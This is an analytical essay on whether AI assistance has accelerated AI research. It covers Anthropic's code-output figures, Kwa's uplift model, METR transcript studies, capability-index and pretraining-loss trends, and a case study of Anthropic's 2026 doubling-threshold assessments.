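In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per person per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had AI agents. The essay gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021–2025 in another. The choice of baseline probably matters little, because output per person stayed level from 2021 through 2024. It then rose to 2.5 times the baseline in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

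The comparison is more convincing because output per person was level for four years, which suggests it would have stayed about the same without AI. If so, the historical baseline is a fair substitute for the counterfactual one.

Anthropic still calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. The result also depends heavily on the unit counted. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, from January 2026, counted pull requests, the packages in which programmers submit their changes, and reported that engineers merged only 67% more of them per day as Claude Code spread through the company. The two figures cover different periods, but the counts could differ widely even for the same week, because a pull request can contain ten lines or ten thousand.

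Company totals are even harder to interpret. Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, describes a lab where daily merges passed 30,000 by September. Hiring would raise that number, and so would agents that split their work into smaller merges.

### From code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for researcher uplift, or serial labor acceleration. Researchers also think, plan experiments, write and talk to each other, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Kwa's simplest model combines code and everything else in a Cobb-Douglas function, the form that Greenblatt uses for labor and compute. If AI speeds up nothing except coding, then

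researcher uplift = *M*<sup>*β*</sup>

where *M* is the factor by which code output has grown and *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With *M* at 8 and *β* at a half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83.

The figure of one half for coding's share of researchers' time is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. The uplift would be 2 if coding took up a third of their time and 4 if it took up two thirds. Kwa keeps *β* fixed for simplicity but says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

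A Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1. One would expect this to matter a great deal, since extra code is worth little if researchers can't think of enough experiments to use it in. But Kwa found that the answer barely changes:

| Elasticity | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
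| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |

The reason is that researchers can change how they spend their time. If code and other work are complements (the top row), researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it and more on whatever is holding them back. To produce eight times as much code in that reduced time, they would need AI to make coding about 23 times as fast. They would also do 1.66 times as much other work, because it would take up 83% of their time instead of 50%. If the two are substitutes (the bottom row), researchers put nearly all their time into coding. A much smaller speedup per hour would then explain the eightfold output, but they would do only a third as much of everything else. Either way, the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

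This is why Kwa prefers records of code output to measurements of coding speed. If we knew only that AI made coding eight times as fast per hour, the same three elasticities would imply uplifts of about 2.2, 2.8 and 4.5. Total output is more informative because it also reflects how much coding people found worth doing.

However, the cancellation is nearly perfect only because 8 happens to be close to *e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, where small changes in the elasticity have no effect on the result. If code output per person grew to 30 times the baseline, the same calculation would give an uplift of 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 at 2. The method therefore becomes less precise as AI gets more productive.

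Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to argue that coding and other research can't be strong complements. If they were perfect complements, code output could at most double, because researchers who used to spend half their time on other work could at most double that work, and any code beyond that would be useless. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, an eightfold increase would require coding to be about 114 times as fast and take up only 3.5% of researchers' time, which Kwa finds implausible. But someone already confident that the two are strong complements could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code they don't need.

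The simple model treats all code alike, but AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, and least with code where a subtle mistake could ruin a training run. Kwa models this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so an eightfold speedup on low-stakes code would mean only a twofold speedup on high-stakes code. If low-stakes code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, this model gives an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66. These figures depend more on the elasticity than the simple model's do, and the low end could fall to about 2.1.

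### Is it really eight times as much work?

All of these results assume that a line of code in 2026 represents as much work as one did in 2024. Kwa considers three reasons it might not.

AI may write longer code for the same task. Ten developers in METR's early 2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines on the tasks with AI. Kwa calls this estimate "sketchy", and the range is 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

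Kwa doubts that the correction is much larger than twofold. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was at 2.5 times the baseline, and newer models don't seem much wordier than older ones, so most of the growth since then should be real. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the initial 2.5-fold rise was real. If that rise were all padding, the real increase would be 3.2-fold, and the simple model would give an uplift of about 1.8. Padding could also get worse as researchers no longer have time to read what their agents write. Anthropic could measure padding fairly easily by having a model strip the unnecessary lines from samples of old human code and new AI code, then comparing how much each sample shrinks.

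The second possibility is that much of the new code does something new but hardly useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The elasticity already allows for some of this, because each extra piece of code is worth less than the last. Kwa also suggests a minimum value for the code, though a very low one. A sensible researcher wouldn't spend an hour directing an agent unless the result was worth at least an hour of coding by hand. If the agent produces 25 hours' worth of code in that time, the code must be worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code.

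Some of the extra work is clearly valuable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR that staff now test many more ideas, including some they would once have skipped because the coding alone would have taken a day or two. Other work is valuable but isn't research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Customers presumably benefited, but the fixes probably didn't make the next model arrive any sooner.

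The eightfold figure also leaves out some research code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* pointed out in 2025 that AI had written a much larger fraction of all useful code than of merged code, because many useful scripts are run once and never merged. Researchers write many such scripts, so merged code may reflect product engineers' work better than researchers' work.

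Third, people may not divide their time sensibly, although every version of Kwa's model assumes they do. They may code with an agent because it is more fun than planning an experiment, or because company policy encourages it. Kwa expects this distortion to grow with the uplift, whereas wordiness should be closer to a constant factor.

Kwa gives less weight to the question of who counts as a contributor. Anthropic divides by the number of distinct authors in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors stopped writing code. The average is also a mean, so a few engineers can raise it a lot. If nine out of ten engineers write as much code as before and the tenth, who runs many agents at once, writes 71 times as much, their average output is eight times the old level. Applying the square-root formula to that mean gives an uplift of 2.8. Applying it to each person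 separately gives the nine an uplift of 1 and the tenth an uplift of 8.4, for an average of about 1.7. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but any such inequality makes the formula exaggerate the uplift when applied to the mean. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing the median.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on the 2025 trial, thinks a doubling is plausible for a single researcher but that Kwa changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. In the simple model, that gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to the 1.55 that Greenblatt guessed for Mythos Preview. Rush is also more suspicious of how Anthropic counts contributors.

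Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5, and Kwa considers one below 2 unlikely. One reason not to go lower is that the model counts only AI's effect on coding. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Under Greenblatt's formulas, if algorithms supply two thirds of progress, Kwa's 2.5 would speed up aggregate progress by about 44%, and the 1.6 implied by Rush's numbers would speed it up by about 20%. Both speedups are well short of a doubling, but they are for the spring of 2026, when code output was still rising steeply.

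### What session transcripts add

Transcripts show which tasks people gave their agents and what the agents produced, so analysts don't have to treat every line of code as equal. METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. For each person and day, it divided the time the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI by the time the person spent on it.

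METR had one language model summarize each transcript and another estimate how long the successful parts would have taken without AI. METR told the second model to ignore failed and abandoned work, the effort of setting up agents, and bugs that only an agent would have introduced. METR measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each period once, even if the person was working with several agents.

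The result ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across staff members. In the first section's terms, this is a current work acceleration for the tasks they did with Claude Code. METR regards it as a soft upper bound on how much more productive they were.

One reason is that people take on more low-value tasks when AI makes them faster. When one staff member looked back at eight pull requests, about 47% of the estimated time without AI was for work that person wouldn't otherwise have done. Another reason is that transcripts leave out everything people do without an agent. If a researcher codes with Claude for four hours at a speedup of 4 and spends four hours in meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI instead of 8, so the overall speedup is 2.5.

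The judge's estimates were probably also too high. METR checked them against 34 human estimates and found them typically within a factor of two or three, but more often too long than too short. The judge tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it assessed each session separately, so it missed cases where somebody had started over in a new one. Its estimates also assumed a generic experienced engineer, although staff mostly work on things they know well. When METR asked several staff members to estimate their own speedup at the end of the day, every answer was lower than the figure from the transcripts.

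The measure of human time could be too low or too high. Half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing anything counts as no time, while typing a single word counts as ten minutes.

An upper bound can still show that a company hasn't reached a safety threshold. If the transcripts of a company's whole research staff gave an average of 3, well short of the 5.3 that Greenblatt's formula requires, and the staff didn't gain even more from AI elsewhere, the company could be fairly confident that it was below the threshold. It could conclude much less from an average of 13, since the true figure could be anywhere below that.

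In the transcripts, the person with the highest speedup ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's 2025 randomized trial had people work on one task at a time, so it may have understated how much AI speeds up people who are good at running several agents. The transcripts cover only seven people, though, so it is hard to tell whether running agents in parallel caused the higher speedup, and some of the extra tasks may not have been worth much.

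Transcripts and code counts can be checked against each other. For one staff member, lines of code committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's estimates of the day's work. Line counts therefore give some information about how much work was done, but they leave over half the variation in the judge's estimates unexplained.

### Time allocation and other internal records

Kwa's table shows why a record of how researchers spend their time would be useful. Coding and other work are complements if Anthropic's researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, and substitutes if they spend 83%. The difference hardly affects the uplift if code output has grown eightfold, but if it has grown 30-fold, the uplift could be 3.5 or 8.5, depending on which share is right.

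The time-tracking software that Chan and colleagues propose, nicknamed "AI-powered Toggl" after a popular app, could collect such data and also show how many hours people spend overseeing AI. Somebody would still have to build it, and few researchers would welcome a program that logs their day. A company could reduce the privacy concerns by keeping only totals for each team.

However, Kwa's estimate depends most on how researchers spent their time before AI, which tracking that starts now can't measure. A company would have to reconstruct this from old calendars or people's memories. It should also record each activity other than coding separately. Suppose researchers used to spend 50% of their time coding, 30% analyzing results and 20% in meetings, and AI now lets them produce eight times as much code and twice as much analysis. The Cobb-Douglas formula gives 8<sup>0.5</sup> × 2<sup>0.3</sup>,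 or about 3.5, compared with 2.83 for code alone. METR (2026) asked for this kind of breakdown in its spring survey, including how much respondents used AI for each activity. A company could ask its staff the same questions until it has better records.

Session records can also show whether AI is starting to help with research judgment, for which Kwa's model includes no speedup. Anthropic picked 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive direction. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether each model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

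Those moments were chosen because the researcher had done badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The test also doesn't measure how much time a better suggestion would have saved. Anthropic could find out by recording how long such detours last and whether they get shorter as the models improve.

Outsiders can't do most of this work, because the records are confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

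## Output trends: capability scores, training efficiency and discoveries

Surveys, trials and work records estimate how much AI helps researchers. Output trends instead show whether AI systems are improving faster than they used to. These trends reflect everything that helps or hinders a company, including slow code review, scarce chips and research that agents do on their own. But they show only the rate of progress with AI assistance, so calculating a multiplier also requires an estimate of the rate without it.

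### Training efficiency

The most direct measure of algorithmic progress is the annual drop in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations reached a certain benchmark score in 2023, and another trained with 10<sup>23</sup> operations reached the same score in 2025, the compute needed would have fallen 100-fold in two years, or tenfold a year.

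Epoch AI describes two ways to estimate how fast training efficiency improves, using data from real models. Researchers can pick a capability level and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. Or they can fit a statistical model in which capability depends on both compute and time. The published estimates, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

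The spread comes mainly from a shortage of data. Companies often don't disclose training compute, and models soon get nearly everything right on a benchmark, so few benchmarks show a long trend. Each line has only a handful of models, so one wrong guess about compute can change the estimate a lot. If the second model in the example really used 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, the gain was fivefold a year instead of tenfold. Some of the lines Epoch AI examined implied gains of 30,000-fold a year.

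Statistical models make fuller use of the data but need more assumptions. One such model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Their methods actually differ in quality, and Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. The estimates also miss most improvements in post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and to be useful.

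Methods that help more in larger training runs also distort the estimates. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies remeasure their progress every few months, which would keep the distortion in their own estimates small. The distortion can be larger in outside estimates that span many years.

These estimates are precise enough to show that algorithmic progress is fast, but not whether its rate has doubled. Epoch AI's 80% interval, from twofold to fiftyfold a year, is equivalent to between 0.6 and 3.6 triplings a year, so the true rate of tripling could increase fivefold and still be within the interval.

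### Capability scores

Researchers can calculate a capability index without knowing how much compute a model used. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so Epoch AI can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI found that the best score on this index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

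In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* applied a more careful test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a coding test called WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It then added another data point and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a complex curve only because it fits past data well.

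Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines predicted those three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves predicted the measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and companies hadn't focused their training on working under these limits. But the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could be hard to detect.

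Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, specifically to several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Companies used more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, and let models use more compute on each answer. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Other abilities may not have sped up as much.

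In data that run to August 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best capability score has risen linearly since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The rate did not increase again during those two years, although coding agents went from a curiosity to a standard tool and Anthropic's code output per engineer rose eightfold. The absence of a second acceleration matters more for the multiplier than the first acceleration does.

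### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements of the company's base models that show a very different curve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques other than pretraining only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

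The measure is log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and note the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Do the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

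loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models released since GPT-3.5, leaving out an internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

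The figure of seven is fragile, though. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts the acceleration anywhere between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The ratio also has a very small denominator, the yearly fall in loss before 2026. If that had been 0.044 instead of 0.022, the same recent progress would count as a 3.5-fold acceleration.

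That denominator may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the record may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would make the decline before 2026 look slower than it was. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI does concede that its sample of code is small.

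Even if every number is right, the break could have happened without AI assistance. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's explanation, once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all that research together and quickly train several larger models on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the null hypothesis.

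Anthropic's record partly tests gw's explanation for OpenAI's large ratio, because a company that never stalled should show a smaller speedup. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's explanation but leaves open why Anthropic sped up at all. The two companies also used different texts, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

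Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. If the new models fell on the old curve, bigger training runs would explain the break. If they fell below it, OpenAI must have found better methods or data, though the plot wouldn't show whether people or AI systems had found them. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. This forecast is weak evidence that AI's largest contribution to pretraining is still to come.

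The ECI shows no break in 2026, but OpenAI's base models could still have begun to improve much faster then, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. METR staff have suggested that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so better reasoning could raise benchmark scores without changing the loss. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from reasoning before 2026 and from pretraining afterwards, the ECI could rise steadily throughout. Techkoll stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

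### Discoveries

Faster progress should also show up in what people and AI systems discover. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collected every public series of discoveries its researchers could find and looked for a change of slope around January 2026. It found a sharp acceleration in cybersecurity, some in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in algorithms.

The cybersecurity counts are striking:

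| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in all of 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Of which marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to June 24) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to August 5) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to August 4) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to August 11) | 26 |

AI gets credit for much of the increase at the first two projects but only a small part at Firefox and Microsoft, where the people who found the flaws may not have mentioned using AI. The number of the most serious flaws has also grown less than the total. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to exploit. Attackers can start exploiting a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so the gap may narrow.

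Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743. Paper counts are a poor measure of discoveries, so METR also checked well-known lists of open math problems. AI had helped solve three listed problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration because the lists are short and solutions have always been rare.

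METR found the least sign of acceleration in algorithms, the area closest to AI research. It tracked seven long-running series, including the NanoGPT training contest, a similar contest for image classifiers, the chess engine Stockfish and the commercial optimization software Gurobi. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 with no sign of acceleration, and its developers credit a language model with one change, which increased its speed by 0.6%. Gurobi's annual speedups from 2022 to 2025 were 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%. AI systems had set records in both training contests, but not by unusually large margins.

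METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported AI advances on every optimization problem they tried. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than on AI searches for faster algorithms, or AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier language models, so outside contests may be a poor measure of what its own staff can do.

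The gains that companies announce can lead to much smaller gains in overall progress. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

### What to subtract before crediting AI

The measures disagree about how much progress has sped up and when:

| Measure | Speedup | Starting |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, before and after a break | 1.9× | April 2024 |
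| ECI, reasoning models against others | 2.3× | September 2024 |
| METR time horizon | 1.4× | October 2024 |
| WeirdML V2 | None detected | |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1× (4–10×) | February 2026 |
| Public records in algorithms | None clear | |

These figures compare the present with the past, so they reflect growing compute, a growing staff and new methods as well as AI assistance. None of them is a progress multiplier. To isolate the effect of AI assistance, one has to subtract what the other changes would have achieved anyway.

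Suppose a developer's effective compute used to triple twice a year, once from larger training runs and once from better algorithms, and now triples four times a year. Its rate of progress has doubled, but most of the increase would have happened without AI. New data centers have raised the contribution of training compute to 1.5 triplings. Hiring researchers and buying chips for experiments would have raised algorithmic progress from 1 tripling to 1.5 without AI, and a new training method devised by the staff adds another half a tripling this year. Without AI, progress would therefore have been 3.5 triplings a year. The multiplier is 4 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.14, for aggregate progress and 2.5 ÷ 2, or 1.25, for algorithmic progress.

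Training compute is the easiest item to subtract, because the developer knows how much it used. Estimating what the extra staff and experiment compute achieved requires a production function, and its exponents and the effect of bottlenecks are uncertain.

New methods are the hardest to account for. A method can speed up progress for years, as reinforcement learning on reasoning did, and on a graph this looks exactly like the effect of AI assistance. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks some of the recent speedup happened because progress got easier, not because research effort increased. That part would have happened without AI too, so it belongs in the counterfactual baseline. But if AI helped invent the method, subtracting the method's whole effect would understate AI's contribution.

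The blogger nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), argued in late 2026 that people had confused speedups from reinforcement learning with speedups from AI assistance. The 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models, which then dominated the top of the index. Nobody credited coding agents, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models had a similar break in late 2025, when agents were good, and many observers credited AI assistance. But each company sped up only once, by about a factor of two. nostalgebraist suggests that the later break may be the same speedup from reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year later.

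This is a serious objection, since OpenAI had coding agents in late 2025 as well. If agents caused Anthropic's break, one would expect a second one at OpenAI. The ECI frontier shows no such break, and OpenAI's pretraining loss does, a few months later, but the stalled training runs could explain it. (The case for crediting AI at Anthropic also draws on the company's own capability index and internal records.)

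Conversely, AI can be helping a lot even when the trend line stays straight. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, research effort has to triple every year to keep algorithmic progress steady. Suppose growth in staff and chips now only doubles research effort each year, and AI assistance supplies the remaining factor of 1.5. The trend stays straight, but after two years AI has raised research effort to 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times what it would have been. If algorithmic progress is proportional to research effort in the short run, as Greenblatt assumes, taking the AI away would then cut algorithmic progress by more than half.

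The ECI's linear rise since 2024 is compatible with this explanation, but also with AI having contributed almost nothing, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic, 2.5, implies an aggregate multiplier of about 1.44. If that held across the leading companies, the index would now be rising by about 10 points a year without AI instead of 14, and something would have to have slowed that underlying progress by nearly a third. Ideas becoming harder to find could explain the slowdown, but in the NanoGPT contest the human effort behind each 1% improvement barely rose while the training time fell by half.

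### Doubled on which scale?

Even the claim that a trend has doubled depends on how the index spaces its scores. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a certain question correctly, next year's model has a 73% chance, and the one after that has an 88% chance. Measured in accuracy, the gains are 23 points and then 15, so progress is slowing. Epoch AI's mathematics index instead uses a model from test theory in which the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty:

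chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

Here *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, ability in the example rises by one unit each year, so progress is steady. Both descriptions fit the same three models.

Time horizons have a similar problem, because METR's trend treats every doubling of task length as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer took a year to make each increase, its progress would be constant when measured in doublings but would speed up when measured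 by the difficulty overcome.

Errors in the human times matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that grows with task difficulty might be an exception, for instance if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but the analysis couldn't test for that.

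Pretraining loss isn't evenly spaced either. In the usual scaling laws, multiplying compute by a given factor removes a fixed percentage of the loss above some minimum, so equal falls in loss take larger and larger multiples of effective compute. Suppose the loss above the minimum is proportional to compute<sup>−0.05</sup>. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.9 takes about 8 times the effective compute, and reducing it from 0.9 to 0.8 takes a further 10.5-fold increase. If loss then fell seven times as fast, effective compute would be growing more than seven times as fast.

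The same doubt applies to the ECI, where it could change the conclusion about whether the pace of progress has doubled. One estimate of the index's acceleration is 90%, just short of a doubling, while another, from 6 to 14 points a year, is well above it. Converting these estimates into effective compute also requires knowing how much effective compute a point represents. If a point near the top of the scale took only two thirds as many triplings of effective compute as a point lower down, the 2.3-fold speedup in points would be a 1.6-fold speedup in effective compute, which is less than a doubling.

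The best models cover each stretch of the scale only once, so we can't use the simpler method of timing their progress over the same stretch before and after AI assistance. A company that is behind covers that stretch later, but it can copy the leaders' methods, so any speedup may not come from AI assistance.

Scores are also least certain at the top of the scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If progress doubled from 14 points a year to 28, a model released three months later would be only 3.5 points above the old trend, which is about the margin of error for a single score. A doubling would therefore have to last for some months before the index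 could confirm it, and the time between finishing a model and testing it would add to the delay. This is a drawback for a trigger.

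## Case study: has Anthropic's pace of progress doubled?

Anthropic has information about its own pace that public trends don't show: how good its unreleased models are, how much compute went into them, and how its staff use AI. Between February and November 2026, it repeatedly had to decide whether AI had sped up its research enough to cross a threshold. Each time it decided that AI had not, until it declared the threshold met on November 10. Five days earlier, METR had published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside the company.

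### From February to September: not yet

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the older threshold, which concerned replacing entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the unpublished evidence behind this judgment, including tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the staff survey. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the published evidence.

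In April, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against the new threshold, a doubled pace of progress, and concluded that the company was well short of it. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt doubted both the fourfold productivity gain that staff had reported and Anthropic's view that doubling the pace would require a gain about ten times as large.

Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic had overstated both its gain and the gain needed to double its pace of progress. These errors would partly cancel out, since the first makes a doubling look closer and the second makes it look further away. Anthropic could therefore have been right that it was well short of a doubling even if both numbers were wrong, and Greenblatt's own estimates also put it well short. Anthropic later became less sure of the fourfold figure.

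On August 14, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. According to Benzinga (2026), the report said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, and that AI made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and could no longer register further improvement. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page document, says the report still rates the risk as "low" but with noticeably less conviction.

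METR read a private version, in which Anthropic was even less definite. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

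METR has a point, because "not yet by a factor of 2" would be just as true of an estimate of 1.3, and someone deciding how worried to be would want to know the actual estimate. Anthropic's wording was accurate, and if its estimate was indeed more likely to be too high than too low, the speedup was probably below 2. But nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, so there must have been a substantial chance that Anthropic had already passed 2.

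Anthropic released more models in September without declaring the threshold met. On September 1, METR (2026) contributed a summary to the system card for one of them, Mythos 5.1. METR relied mainly on material Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of the team that tracks AI's effect on research. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days, including an open-ended research task and a low-budget version of the NanoGPT contest. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it, so the summary is a useful second reading of Anthropic's evidence but not an independent check.

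Anthropic's published estimates were rising by then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) cites a speedup of at least 1.5 from the late-September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 from a card for one of the smaller Haiku models.

### What METR could see

METR's investigation was far more thorough than its September summary. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling its access "unprecedented" and saying that it included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, as well as forecasts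 for a future model.

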